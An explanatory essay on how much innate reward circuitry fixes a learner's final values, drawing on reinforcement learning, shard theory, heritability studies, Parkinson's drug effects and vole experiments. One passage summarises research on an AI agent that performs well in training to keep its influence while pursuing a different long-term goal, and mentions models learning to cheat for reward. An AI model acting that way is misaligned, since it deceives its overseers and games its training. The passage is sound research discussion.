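# How much of a learner's final values does its built-in reward circuitry determine?

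## What it means for reward to determine values

Anything that learns from reward, whether a child, a mouse or a computer program, starts with a built-in signal that registers some outcomes as good or bad. It ends up caring about many things that this signal does not cover. Neuroscientists, behaviour geneticists and AI researchers have all asked how much of the learner's final values the signal determines.

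Two children born with the same liking for sweet things and praise could grow up to want different things. One might grow up in a fishing port, where adults praise children who handle boats well, and want a boat at twenty. The other might grow up in an inland town that is proud of its choir, and want to sing at that age. Neither was born with these wants, but both wants plausibly grew out of the same two likings.

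The sweetness half of the example is close to fact. Newborns smack their lips at sugar solution more than at water or anything bitter, according to *The Regulation of Energy Intake in Infancy* (2025). Experience seems to have little effect on the general liking for sweetness. *Sugar-Sweetened Beverages and Childhood Obesity* (2026) reports a cohort in which infants' exposure to sweetness between 3 and 12 months had no association with how much they liked it at 6 or 12 months. Experience may have more effect on which sweet things children like. *Determinants of Sweetness Preference* (2020) describes a study by Beauchamp and Moran of two-year-olds, some of whom had drunk sweetened water as babies. Those children drank more sweetened water than the others, but no more Kool-Aid, which served as the unfamiliar sweet drink. Children who had drunk Kool-Aid before did drink more of it, though they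 may have had it before because they liked it. The wider evidence is mixed. In a systematic review summarised in *Sweetness preference and its impact on energy intake and body weight* (2023), three of ten intervention studies found that early exposure to sweetness raised later intake, and seven found no effect. The example also assumes that the liking for praise is unlearned. People do work for approval much as they work for food or money, but they could have learned part of that.

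A *reward function* is the rule, fixed before learning, that gives each outcome its amount of reward. A programmer usually writes it for an artificial agent. In people, the *innate reward circuitry*, a set of genetically built parts of the brain, does the same job. *Learned value estimates* are the learner's running predictions of how much reward will follow from a given situation. *Final values* are what the learner pursues for its own sake after learning, as its choices in new situations show. The *environment* is everything the learner meets while learning, including other people, culture and training data. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes how Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, similarly divides the brain into a large subsystem that learns from experience and a mostly hardwired one that supplies the reward signals that shape the learning.

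### How reward turns into preference

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies learning from reward, and one of its standard methods is temporal-difference learning. The learner keeps a number V(s) for every situation s, its estimate of the reward still to come. When it moves from s to a new situation s′ and receives reward r, it works out how wrong the estimate was and corrects it:

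δ = [r + V(s′)] − V(s)

V_new(s) = V_old(s) + δ

The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, gives the example of a mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese. Say the cheese is worth 1 and all estimates start at 0. Then δ is 1, and the value of the sound rises to 1. On the next trial δ is 1 − 1 = 0, because the mouse now expects the cheese and has nothing left to learn. (Practical versions add only a fraction of δ each time, so learning takes many trials.)

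If a door now opens shortly before the sound, going from door to sound brings no cheese, so r is 0. But the sound already has a value of 1, so δ for the door is [0 + 1] − 0 = 1. The door becomes valuable too, even though it is two steps away from any food. Repeated over years, this process can lead a learner to value things far removed from anything in its reward function.

Some dopamine neurons in the brain fire in roughly the pattern of δ. Wolfram Schultz's group recorded from monkeys and found dopamine neurons that at first fired when a drop of juice arrived. After training, they fired at the light that signaled the juice. If the juice failed to come, their firing dropped below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due.

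The two children have the same reward function and learning rule, and only the sequence of events differs. In the port, boats lead to praise, so the child's estimate for boats rises, while the inland child's estimate stays at zero.

But a value estimate is a prediction, so it can be unlearned. If the young sailor moves somewhere nobody cares about boats, the first outing gives a δ of 0 − 1 = −1, and on this rule the estimate eventually falls back to where it began. Someone who keeps sailing for thirty years without an audience must either be getting reward from something else about it or have come to want sailing for its own sake. These explanations are hard to tell apart in people because people never stop learning. With an artificial agent, researchers can turn off learning, put the agent somewhere new and watch what it pursues.

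Other methods don't need value estimates. *Policy-gradient* methods adjust the learner's tendencies to act. When an action brings more reward than usual, the learner becomes more likely to take similar actions in similar situations.

### Reward as training signal and reward as goal

Textbooks commonly describe a reinforcement learner as an agent that aims to maximise reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that this description confuses what trains the learner with what the trained learner wants. AI safety researchers have debated the essay ever since.

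Turner's example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain. The brain then identifies which thoughts and decisions led to the reward and makes them more likely next time, a process called credit assignment. Those thoughts were things like "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to hang out with my friends", and few of them were about reward. So the reward strengthens habits and wants concerning pizza, shops and friends. If the person had been thinking "this will activate my reward circuitry", the reward would strengthen that thought instead, and Turner grants that this is one way to come to want reward itself.

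We can test whether a learner is a *reward optimizer*, in the essay's sense, by seeing whether it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. For example, a trainer might press a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in the bin. Turner expects that the robot won't grab the button even once it understands what the button does, because training has strengthened its rubbish-collecting but never its button-seeking.

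Selecting for agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that want reward, though people often argue that it should. Training selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then agents that want the goal, red things or reward all score the same. Theorems showing that certain algorithms converge on the policy that collects the most reward possible assume a learner that tries everything often enough. Turner points out that if these theorems held for people, everyone would eventually seek out a sufficiently rewarding drug, even one on the far side of the world.

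A note added to the essay in 2023 limits its argument to policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the world, and people plan all the time. A program that searches ahead for the moves with the highest predicted reward is aiming at reward in the ordinary sense. Even simple training can produce something like this. Suppose a network chooses between two levers, only one of which gives reward, and the rewarded lever changes occasionally. A network with no memory learns to pull left and keeps doing so after the change, but one that can see its recent rewards can learn to switch after a few failures, with no further training. That behaviour is much closer to pursuing reward. Turner also concedes that most people offered a choice between pizza without the pleasure and the pleasure without pizza would take the pleasure, which counts against the essay's picture of human motives.

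Nothing in the definition of reinforcement learning makes reward the trained learner's goal, so whether a given learner ends up wanting reward is an empirical question.

De Font-Reaulx approaches the same split from philosophy. In theories of reward, reward is supposed to be both a simple innate signal that drives learning and what the agent is ultimately after. If the signal is the goal, then science and love are only means to triggering responses to food and sex. If a person's mature goals are the reward, we still need an explanation of how the person learned them. De Font-Reaulx proposes treating reward as evidence about what is worth having, much as the retinal image is evidence about how far away an object is. A person who knows that a drug produces a false signal can then discount it, as one discounts an optical illusion. De Font-Reaulx acknowledges that if the signal misleads systematically,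 as sugar does for a creature whose real interest is healthy eating, the learner's estimates of value never settle on the right answer.

### What else could fix final values

If several sets of values earn the same reward, something other than reward must determine which set the learner ends up with. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) describe a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests and for a good score from a second model that grades its work. An agent would do very well in this training if it wanted reward, if it wanted something quite different in the long run, such as a world full of paperclips, and performed well now to keep its influence, or if it had a patchwork of narrower wants that happened to produce high scores. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* notes that near-identical behaviour in training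 can be followed by "radically different outcomes in deployment".

Besides the reward function, three things could help determine which values a learner ends up with. The first is its *environment*, which for a language model includes all the text it learned from before it received any reward. The second is the learner's *design*, including its learning rule, its wiring, and any built-in bias towards goals that are simple to represent or quick to act on. The third is *chance*. An agent cannot learn from an action it never tries, and Mallen and Shlegeris think many current language models finish training without learning certain forms of cheating that would have earned reward, simply because they never happened to try them. Human lives involve plenty of chance too. Byrnes (2025), in *Heritability*, imagines identical twins with similar kinds of friends, one of whom happens to have a friend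 who introduces them to a spouse and a job.

Genes affect more than one item on this list. They build both the reward circuitry and the rest of the brain. They also affect the environment, because they influence a person's looks and temperament, which change how other people treat that person.

### Three senses of "determine"

People who ask whether reward determines values may have any of three questions in mind.

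*Share of differences.* Across a population of learners, how much of the variation in final values goes with variation in their reward functions?

One way to measure how much reward determines values is to ask how accurately an observer could predict a learner's choices from its reward function. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formalizes a similar question. The task is to find a rule that takes an agent's training pipeline and returns its preferences, meaning the probability that it goes for one object when another is also available. The best rule is the one whose probabilities are closest to the agent's actual ones. However, this rule uses the whole training pipeline, and a prediction from reward alone would have much less information to go on.

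One way to measure how much reward determines values is to ask how different the final values would be if the reward function had been different and everything else the same. Byrnes (2026), in *New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety*, argues that innate mechanisms in the hypothalamus and brainstem ultimately ground all human motivations. If so, a large enough change to those mechanisms would change nearly everything a person wants. Even then, someone who inspected the circuitry might not be able to predict a specific value, such as a love of sailing.

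The two children show that the answers can differ widely. Their reward circuitry is identical, so it accounts for none of the difference between them. It also doesn't help much in predicting what either child wants unless we know the child's town. But if neither child had cared about praise, the boat and the choir might not have mattered to them.

### What a heritability figure measures

Much of the human evidence comes as heritability figures. *Heritability* is the share of the differences in a trait, within one population, that goes with genetic differences:

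heritability = genetic variance ÷ total variance

Researchers usually estimate it by comparing identical with fraternal twins.

To judge a trait's heritability, Byrnes suggests asking how much variation would remain if everyone in the world had the same DNA. Genes build arms, but almost everyone has two, and most exceptions are probably due to accidents. Identical DNA would reduce the variation only a little, so the heritability of arm number is low. People's native languages differ widely, but identical DNA would leave those differences unchanged, so the heritability of native language across the world is zero. Eye colour would lose most of its variation, so its heritability is high.

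Heritability is a ratio, so it can change even when the effects of genes stay the same. Suppose genetic and environmental differences each contribute 50 units of variance to a test score. Heritability is then 50 ÷ 100, or 0.5. If better schools for the worst-off halve the environmental variance, heritability rises to 50 ÷ 75, or about 0.67. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* uses equal schooling to make this point, and also gives the opposite case of a population of clones, in which every trait has a heritability of zero.

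So a heritability figure measures only how much of the difference between people is due to genes. It is a poor guide to prediction in the sense above. The number of arms a person has shows low heritability, yet "two" is an excellent guess for anyone with a human genome. Within one population, heritability does limit how well genes could rank people, but only loosely. At a heritability of 0.5, perfect knowledge of everyone's genetic effects would cut the typical error of a guess by only about 30 per cent.

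Heritability also doesn't measure how much a trait would change if its causes were altered. The number of arms people have has low heritability, but altering the genes that build limbs could change it drastically. Nor does high heritability show that the environment has no effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a gene for an enzyme that works only below a certain temperature. Carriers would differ from non-carriers if everyone were raised in the cold, but raising everyone in warm conditions would remove the difference.

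Heritability measures the share of differences in a trait that is due to genetic differences, by any route. Byrnes cites an example from the sociologist Christopher Jencks, in which a society despises red-haired children, starves them and keeps them out of good schools. Genes for red hair would be associated with low test scores there, and a twin study would count the effect as genetic. If a value such as religious devotion is 40 per cent heritable, genetic effects on reward circuitry could account for nearly all of that 40 per cent or nearly none of it.

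## Whether genes can set values directly or only set the reward

If religious devotion is 40 per cent heritable, something physical must connect people's genes to their devotion. Genes might create the desire directly, by wiring up a circuit that responds to the idea of God, or they might build only the reward circuitry, with the desire developing from whatever that circuitry rewards. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued in 2022 that it is nearly impossible for genes to set abstract values directly. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, replied that behaviour genetics contradicts the theory they built on this argument.

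### Why a learned concept is hard to wire

Turner starts from an engineering problem. Suppose a programmer wants an AI system to value trees. The system will learn a concept of trees during training, and the programmer wants to write code beforehand that will find this concept and count how many trees the system believes there are. The code would have nothing to connect to, because nobody knows before training which parts of the network will represent trees, or in what form.

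According to Turner, genes face the same obstacle because they lay down the brain's wiring before the brain has learned anything. Steve Byrnes, whose picture of the brain Turner and Pope drew on heavily, illustrates the difficulty with a deliberately silly plan in which genes connect neurons number 89,642 and 976,387 of the temporal lobe to the brain's fear centres, on the assumption that those two cells represent death in everyone. Small children have no concept of death. When they acquire one, it may well be in roughly the same region of most people's brains, but it is unlikely to be in the same cells. So if people fear death, the fear must arise some other way.

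The same reasoning applies to many things people care about. Genes could not build a circuit that fires when, and only when, someone is thinking about their family, gaining power, or cheating on a partner. They can, however, attach a response to raw sensation, because the nerve cells leading from the eye sit in predictable places. Turner does not object to an inborn detector for cute faces that takes its input from the retina and triggers reward.

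Genes could locate a learned concept if concepts always formed in the same places relative to one another. Edge detectors form at the back of the brain in nearly everyone, shape detectors form nearby, and perhaps the concept of a person always forms at some fixed distance from both. Turner objects that the brains of people born blind are organized quite differently, so the usual spot would hold something else, yet blind people care about others as much as anyone does. This is a good reply to that proposal, though it can't rule out every more sophisticated one. Turner put the chance that genes reach several such concepts at about 8 per cent after one conversation, and at 3 per cent a few weeks later, after reading about chicks. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz had thought pecking was innate, but embryological work traced it to movements the chick makes inside the egg.

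Pope also argues from storage capacity. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, or 6 billion bits at two bits each. Jacob Cannell, another participant in the debate, estimates that the synapses in the cortex and cerebellum can store around 10^15 bits, more than 100,000 times as much. Pope concludes that the brain must learn most of what it contains. But a short program can produce a very long output, as a few lines of code can print a million digits of pi, so the genome's size limits only how much arbitrary detail it can specify. It has plenty of room for one fear-of-death detector. The storage argument therefore adds little to the main obstacle to such a detector, which is the missing address.

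### Indirect routes through the senses and the body

Turner and Pope accept that genes steer people towards particular values by cruder means. Their standard example is imprinting. A newly hatched chick starts to follow whatever large thing moves around near it, normally its mother. The chick is born with a rough visual detector that works for a short period. It then learns what its mother looks like and follows only her. If a human is there instead during that period, the chick follows the human.

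Cannell thinks much of human motivation works this way, and calls the mechanism *proxy matching*. A simple inborn circuit correlates with the right concept early in life and trains the learned concept, which then replaces the circuit. Sexual attraction could start from inborn responses to faces and body shapes. Siblings normally feel no attraction to each other, possibly because an inborn circuit dampens it toward whoever was most familiar in childhood. Rough proxies like these would explain errors such as sexual responses to pictures and attraction between relatives who grew up apart.

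Turner replied that imprinting relies on sights and sounds, which the original argument had already allowed, and asked what the proxy could be for an idea such as "this person is cheating me". Cannell's closest answer was an account of jealousy, in which attraction first fixes attention on one person, and inborn detectors for smiles, gaze and tone of voice then pick up that person's interest in somebody else. Neither Cannell nor Turner had brain measurements that would settle whether this account is right. By this point, both thought that a crude detector plus ordinary experience usually yields the right concept, but they disagreed about how many human concerns have a good enough detector.

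Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, objected that Turner had considered only the outward senses. Animals regulated hunger and temperature and responded to danger long before they had a cortex, and the cortex constantly receives signals about the body's state. When a stranger pulls out a knife, old circuits trigger the release of stress hormones. The cortex learns to predict the resulting feeling, so the concept of an armed stranger becomes tied to fear without the genome having to specify where that concept is in the brain. Turner agreed that the older circuitry deserved more attention, but doubted that anyone had shown that it influences abstract ideas.

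Byrnes describes a more exact version of this route. Genes can fix which bodily signal a part of the brain learns to predict, such as a flinch or the taste of food. Experience then determines what predicts that signal. After a few bad appointments, the thought of the dentist is enough to set off the flinch, even though the inborn part contains nothing about dentists.

If this is right, genes influence abstract values mostly through simple signals, and what those signals become associated with depends on the person's life.

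### Shard theory

Turner and Pope built a general theory of values on this foundation, which they call shard theory. *Shard Theory*, an overview from the same year, describes it as a research programme relating the rewards a learner receives to the values it learns. A *shard* is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts. In an example from CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a friend's smile is rewarding, and credit assignment strengthens thoughts such as deciding to meet up or tell a joke. With repetition, these thoughts become a friendship shard.

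A shard makes a person more likely to choose plans like those that led to reward in the past. For example, a juice shard becomes active when juice is within reach and makes the person more likely to choose plans that end in drinking it. Several shards may be active at once, and what the person does depends on how they combine. Turner and Pope compare most shards to thermostats and do not picture shards as little people inside the head.

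On this theory, a person's values are numerous and specific, while the reward circuitry that started them off is crude. Byrnes agrees that the values are numerous but doesn't think the circuitry is crude. A person might like a certain brand of chocolate, the Charles River, a neighbour called Dani and 5,000 other things, and nobody supposes there is a gene for each. Genes for taste help explain the chocolate, and a first kiss on the riverbank might help explain the river. Byrnes guesses that describing the innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything one adult likes would take millions or billions.

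If this rough guess is even close to right, the large majority of the differences in what adults like come from outside the reward function.

### Miller's objections

Miller read shard theory as a modern blank-slate theory. Miller pointed out that even the strictest behaviourists allowed that sugar is innately rewarding, so a theory can admit a few inborn rewards and still belong to that tradition. Miller also rejected the inaccessibility argument. Genes build slightly different brains, Miller argued, and the animals whose brains work better leave more descendants, so genes never have to find anything in a finished brain. If the inaccessibility argument were sound, it would also show that genes cannot build a spine or a retina.

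This objection confuses how evolution selects genes with what those genes do during a single life. Turner agrees that evolution favoured people who avoid dying, but the dispute is about how the favoured genes produce that avoidance. Babies blink at a puff of air from birth, so genes plausibly specify the blinking circuit directly, whereas no baby is born fearing death in the abstract. Pope compared the inaccessibility argument to using chemistry to narrow down how a cell works, given that it plainly does work. The spine is a poor comparison because it doesn't have to connect to anything whose position depends on learning.

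Miller's stronger argument is that an animal's body can encode a fear of death in every sense that matters to a biologist. Jumping spiders have extra eyes facing backwards that detect predators, and many prey animals have eyes on the sides of their heads. Genes can also rely on experiences every child is sure to have. The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argued that the genome doesn't need to store the basics of physics, since all children handle objects that fall and collide. Similarly, lungs grow properly only in air, but nobody says their shape is learned. On this view, a value could be "learned" and still turn out much the same in everyone, because the relevant experience is unavoidable.

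Turner and Pope could accept all of this, and largely did. But it limits what follows from their argument, because a value can be learned even if it could not easily have been different.

#### Heritable values

Miller's main evidence was that values are heritable, including abstract ones such as religious and political attitudes. Heritability across human traits is typically around a half, and growing up in the same home usually explains little of the variation. Miller took this to be inconsistent with the view that people build up their values from a few simple rewards that everyone shares.

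Pope was surprised by the last part. Shard theory doesn't require everyone to have the same reward circuitry, and Pope had guessed that genes account for about half of the variation in values. People could differ genetically in how rewarding they find company or novelty, and those differences could lead to different politics. As evidence that animals vary like this, Pope cited the breeding of tame foxes, which could not have worked unless some foxes had started out genetically more disposed to tameness. The breeding does show a heritable difference, but the tameness could have come from a weaker stress response rather than a stronger taste for human company.

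Turner replied differently, noting that mathematical ability is also heritable but can hardly be hard-wired, because algebra did not exist for most of human history. Genes that change how quickly or flexibly some region of the cortex learns would be enough to make it heritable. Turner expects similar explanations for heritable biases.

Both replies work, but they also limit what heritability can show. Pope said that shard theory predicts no particular level of heritability and excludes only extreme genetic determinism. Since the theory fits almost any heritability figure, the figure doesn't support it either. Turner's reply is also a reason not to treat heritability as a measure of reward, since in the mathematical case the genes act on learning and the reward function may be the same for everyone.

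#### Rising heritability

Miller also pointed out that genetic influence often rises as people grow up. If genes set up the reward system before birth and upbringing does everything afterwards, that influence should fade. In intelligence, the best-known case, heritability rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adults.

Pope answered that the reward system keeps operating throughout life. An artificial agent behaves randomly when training begins, and its reward function has no effect on its behavior at first but a growing effect as training continues. Byrnes imagines a person, Alice, whose innate reward function makes authoritarian ideas appealing, but who never hears any during her sheltered childhood. She will not be an authoritarian as a child, but by forty she will have met many people and read a lot, and will probably have come across the ideas and liked them.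 Byrnes adds that the reward function itself changes with age, most obviously at puberty.

So a theory based on reward can explain why heritability rises with age, but so can theories that don't involve reward. Block (1995), in *How heritability misleads about race*, suggests that people's environments may become more alike as they grow up. Some parents hardly speak to their children and others talk to them constantly, whereas adults in one country share much the same culture. Heritability would then rise, as it does when schools become more equal. Block also notes a proposal by the psychologists Sandra Scarr and Kathleen McCartney that older people choose more of their own surroundings. The age trend therefore refutes the theory Miller described, in which genes have no further effect after birth, but it gives no reason to prefer a reward-based theory to the alternatives.

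#### Genes and the cortex

Shard theory assumes that the cortex starts out more or less random at small scales. Miller cited two kinds of evidence to challenge this: brain-imaging studies that found heritable differences in structure and wiring across the whole cortex, and an atlas of the human brain in which more than 80 per cent of genes are active in at least one of 190 structures.

Byrnes replied that the assumption concerns only local detail. Byrnes thinks the large-scale wiring of the cortex is mostly or entirely innate and inclines each area to learn certain kinds of pattern. Similarly, engineers building image-recognition networks fix which layer feeds which and make neighbouring pixels share connections, but start the individual connection strengths at random. Pope pointed out that engineers can also choose the distribution of those random strengths, which changes how the network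 learns.

The replies successfully defend the assumption, but they involve conceding that genes shape the learner as well as its reward. That concession matters more for this question than the assumption does, because two people with identical reward circuitry could end up with different values if their cortexes learn differently.

### Continuous learning

Byrnes (2023), in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, argues that personality can be largely independent of upbringing even if people acquire their goals by learning from reward. Many people find these two beliefs contradictory because they reason that if reward forms values, parents should form them, since parents hand out most of the rewards in childhood. According to Byrnes, this reasoning wrongly assumes that learning stops when childhood does and that parents control the reward.

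On the first point, Byrnes contrasts two stories. In the *learn-then-get-stuck* story, a child acquires patterns of thought and behaviour and keeps them for life. In the *continuous-learning* story, people keep drifting towards whatever their innate reward function responds to in their current surroundings. A child who lives with parents learns what feels good around them, then later learns what feels good among friends, and then as an adult in society.

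The two accounts make different predictions about adults. If learning gets stuck, people who grew up in the same home should still resemble each other at forty, whatever has happened to them since, and a society's attitudes should change mainly as older people die. If learning continues, the influence of the home should fade once people leave it. Two adults with similar reward circuitry in similar surroundings should become more alike, even if they had very different childhoods. Adults should also change when they move or when their society changes.

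Byrnes favours continuous learning because the effects of parenting mostly fade by adulthood, public opinion on some subjects has shifted faster than generations replace each other, and many people behave quite differently with their families than with their friends. But regional accents last for life, and so do some childhood phobias. Byrnes also needs to show that the reward function is what replaces childhood lessons, and the fading of parental influence shows only that those lessons wear off. Byrnes's claim that heritable differences in reward are a major reason why adult personality is heritable is a hypothesis.

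The story also depends on people trying things out, because a person can't settle on the most rewarding way of life without encountering it. One commenter on Byrnes's essay objected that nobody could search the whole range of possible lives in a lifetime, so the early steps still matter. Byrnes accepts a version of this in his later essay, *Heritability*. By adulthood a person has had about 200,000 hours of experience and has surely tried being dishonest, or vain, and found out whether it appeals. But an average American has only about a 1-in-100,000 chance of living in Churubusco, Indiana, while someone who grew up there has a much better chance, simply because they know the town exists and what life there is like. The same goes for unusual hobbies and careers.

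The theory therefore predicts that innate reward does most to determine values that everyone gets to sample, and least where the options are obscure. The young sailor from the fishing port is an example of the second case, because the inland child might never find out how well boats suited their reward circuitry.

### Why parents control so little of the reward

The second mistake concerns who delivers the reward. Byrnes points out that if a child enjoys defiant thoughts and the parents praise obedience, the inner reward has three advantages over the praise. It arrives at the exact moment of the defiant thought, while the parents see only behaviour and may praise a child who broke the rules without being caught. It is rewarding by definition, whereas the child may be indifferent to praise or even dislike it. It might also come 3,000 times a day, by Byrnes's illustrative numbers, compared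 with a few times for praise.

Parents are therefore part of the environment the child learns in, and they don't set the child's reward function. The child learns from them how to do well in their presence, which may include hiding things.

This account doesn't explain how genes could build a reward for defiant thoughts. Such a reward seems to need a circuit that can recognize defiant thoughts, and if the inaccessibility argument is right, genes cannot build one. Alice's taste for authoritarian ideas raises the same problem. Byrnes acknowledges this and says the answer must be convoluted and that science has not found it yet. Until someone does, the claim that genes influence abstract values *through reward* depends on some chain of simpler signals, perhaps like the one in the flinch and dentist example, that nobody has fully traced.

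### Routes that bypass reward

Meanwhile genes have several ways of influencing values that leave the reward function alone.

*Learning settings.* Engineers who build learning systems choose how fast the system learns, how much it explores and how its learning rate changes over time. Brains presumably have counterparts to these settings, and genes presumably affect them. Suppose that two people enjoy music equally, but one picks up finger movements twice as fast. That person will get more out of each hour of practice and is more likely to become a devoted violinist. (Some settings are hard to classify. A strong drive to explore might count as part of the learning rule or as an innate reward for novelty.)

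Another comment on *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* describes someone whose genes make them small and weak. Aggressive people and wild activities are more dangerous for that person, so ordinary learning from pain and fear will make them more cautious. A twin study would find that this caution is heritable, but the genes responsible would be those for height and muscle.

Genes can act through how other people treat a person. Christopher Jencks's red-haired children are an example, since genes determine their hair colour and society determines how they are treated for it. Block calls such effects *indirect*: a gene directly changes one thing, and that change interacts with the environment to alter another. He notes that wearing earrings used to be highly heritable, because only women wore them and sex depends on chromosomes. Scarr and McCartney thought it likely that smiling,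 active babies get more attention than sober, passive ones. If attention in infancy made people more trusting, genes that made babies smile more would indirectly make trust heritable.

Twin studies find some heritability even in the number of toys a child has and the hours it spends watching television. In one questionnaire study that Block cites, the heritability of having had one's back rubbed in the past year was 92 per cent for men and 21 per cent for women. Since there are no genes for back rubs, any explanation of these figures must involve other people.

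Reading DNA directly has not separated the routes either. A *polygenic score* adds up the small statistical associations between a trait and many DNA variants. According to figures in *Heritability*, the best score for years of schooling accounted for 13 per cent of the variation among unrelated people, but only 3 per cent once researchers controlled for the parents' DNA. Much of the apparent genetic effect reflected the kind of family a child came from. The drop for height was smaller, from 34 to 28 per cent. The remaining 3 per cent for schooling could still include effects like Jencks's, because brothers and sisters differ in hair colour. *Challenging the utility of polygenic scores for social science* gives "downward causation", in which society treats people differently according to genetically influenced features, as one reason why separating genetic from environmental influences is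 impracticable.

Researchers disagree about whether it is a defect that heritability counts indirect effects of genes. Block thinks it makes heritability a poor scientific concept, since an apparent genetic effect may be the result of prejudice. Byrnes thinks the definition requires counting indirect effects. If strong-willed children provoke strict parenting, and strictness has lasting effects, those effects are heritable and a twin study is right to include them. Each position suits a different purpose. Someone who wants to predict how an adopted child will turn out can ignore how the genes produce their effects, but someone who wants to know what reward contributes needs to know which effects come through it.

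For that purpose, heritability gives little more than an upper limit on the contribution of reward circuitry. The limit covers only *genetic* differences in the circuitry, because accidents of development can make the reward circuits of identical twins differ, and a twin study counts that as non-shared environment. It also leaves out likings that everybody is born with, such as the two children's liking for praise. Moore and Shenk (2016), in *The heritability fallacy*, say heritability figures have little value except in very rare cases. That seems too harsh when the figure is low, because a low limit is informative, but more reasonable when the figure is around a half, as it is for many values.

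### Changing the circuitry itself

A more direct way to find out what reward circuitry does is to alter it and see what the learner then pursues. Doctors have unintentionally done something close to this to many people with Parkinson's disease, which kills dopamine neurons. One class of treatment, the dopamine agonists, compensates for the loss by stimulating dopamine receptors directly, including those in circuits that handle reward.

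Weintraub and colleagues (2010), in *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease*, assessed 3,090 patients being treated for Parkinson's disease at 46 clinics in the United States and Canada for compulsive gambling, compulsive buying, compulsive sexual behaviour and binge eating. Of the patients taking a dopamine agonist, 17.1 per cent had at least one of these problems, compared with 6.9 per cent of those not taking one. Across the whole sample, 5.7 per cent had compulsive buying, 5.0 per cent compulsive gambling, 4.3 per cent binge eating and 3.5 per cent compulsive sexual behaviour.

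The study observed patients at only one point in time, and doctors had chosen who received which drug, so the comparison alone cannot prove that the drugs were responsible. Later work strengthens the case. In 2013 Weintraub and colleagues screened 168 newly diagnosed patients who had not yet taken any medication and found symptoms of this kind in 18.5 per cent of them, compared with 20.3 per cent of 143 healthy people. The disease by itself therefore does not seem to raise the risk. These figures are higher because screening for symptoms picks up milder cases. Corvol and colleagues (2018) followed 411 patients in France for up to five years and estimated that about 52 per cent of those who had ever taken an agonist would develop such a disorder within five years, compared with 12 per cent of those who never had. The disorders gradually went away after patients stopped the drug.

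The prediction error δ suggests a mechanism. When a gamble loses, dopamine firing normally dips, which lowers the estimated value of gambling. A drug that keeps stimulating the receptors could hide the dip, so that patients would still learn from wins but not from losses. Frank, Seeberger and O'Reilly (2004), in *By Carrot or by Stick*, found results consistent with this. Their patients learned by trial and error which symbols tended to be correct. On medication they were better at picking the symbols that were usually correct, and off medication they were better at avoiding those that were usually incorrect.

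These patients are probably the best human evidence that changing the reward system changes what people pursue, with genes and upbringing held fixed. But no one could have predicted from the drug alone which pursuit a given patient would take up. One class of drug led some people to gambling and others to shopping or food, and more than four in five of those taking it had none of the four problems. Risk was higher among younger patients, smokers, unmarried people, those with a family history of gambling, and residents of the United States compared with Canadians. Whether the new pursuits count as final values is doubtful, since many patients experience them as compulsions they would rather not have. Their disappearance after the drug stops is equally consistent with continuous learning and with the drug having only boosted impulses without changing any learned value.

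Experiments on animals can alter a single component from birth. Prairie voles are small rodents that, unlike most mammals, form lasting pairs. For decades the standard explanation for this bonding involved oxytocin acting on reward areas of the brain. Drugs that block the oxytocin receptor there stop females from coming to prefer their mates. Work on the related hormone vasopressin gave similar results. Lim and colleagues (2004) used a virus to add vasopressin receptors to a reward area in male meadow voles, a promiscuous species, and the males began to prefer familiar partners.

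Berendzen and colleagues (2023), in *Oxytocin Receptor Is Not Required for Social Attachment in Prairie Voles*, used gene editing to breed three lines of voles with no working oxytocin receptor. They let the animals pair up and then gave each one a choice between its partner and a stranger of the opposite sex. Both males and females still preferred their partners, contrary to the standard account that this preference depends on the receptor. Mothers without the receptor also gave birth and raised pups to weaning.

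Unlike an adult given a blocking drug, an animal that develops without the receptor has time to adjust and may come to rely on other circuits. Further experiments did find deficits in the edited voles. The same laboratory reported in 2024 that the receptor helps a preference form early in a pairing, and that bonded voles without it were less likely to reject new potential mates. Black and colleagues (2025) found that in same-sex friendships, normal voles preferred a familiar companion after a day together, while voles without the receptor took about a week. In a group, voles without the receptor were also less selective about whom they spent time with.

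Removing one inborn part of the system slowed attachment and made it less exclusive, but did not eliminate it. A value with several innate supports can survive the loss of any one of them, so it is risky to infer the total influence of reward circuitry from an experiment that changes only one part.

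## Political attitudes in identical and fraternal twins

Researchers cannot breed children who lack a particular receptor to test its effect on their politics, so they study abstract human values mostly through naturally occurring differences. Twins have supplied much of the evidence. Identical twins come from one fertilized egg and have the same DNA, while fraternal twins come from two and share, on average, half of the DNA that varies between people, as other siblings do. Both kinds usually grow up together, so comparing them holds age and home roughly constant while the amount of shared DNA varies. The resulting heritability estimate, like any other, covers every route from genes to politics, including those that bypass reward circuitry.

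Political attitudes are a good test of how far genetic influence extends, since no inborn circuit could contain an opinion about property tax. The evidence is plentiful, but it is mostly questionnaire answers, which are a weaker sign of someone's final values than choices in new situations would be.

### From two correlations to three shares

Twin researchers measure a trait in both members of many pairs and calculate a correlation for each kind of twin. A correlation of 1 means twins' scores match perfectly, and 0 means twins are no more alike than strangers. The correlation is called rMZ for identical (monozygotic) twins and rDZ for fraternal (dizygotic) twins.

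The next step is to divide the total variance in the trait, set to 1, into three shares. A is the share due to additive genetic effects, meaning effects that simply sum from one gene to the next. C, for "common", is the share due to the shared environment. E is the share due to the non-shared environment, including chance and measurement error. Identical twins have all of A and all of C in common, while fraternal twins have half of A and all of C:

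rMZ = A + C

rDZ = ½A + C

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves rMZ − rDZ = ½A. Doubling that gives A, and the other two shares follow:

A = 2(rMZ − rDZ)

C = rMZ − A = 2rDZ − rMZ

E = 1 − rMZ

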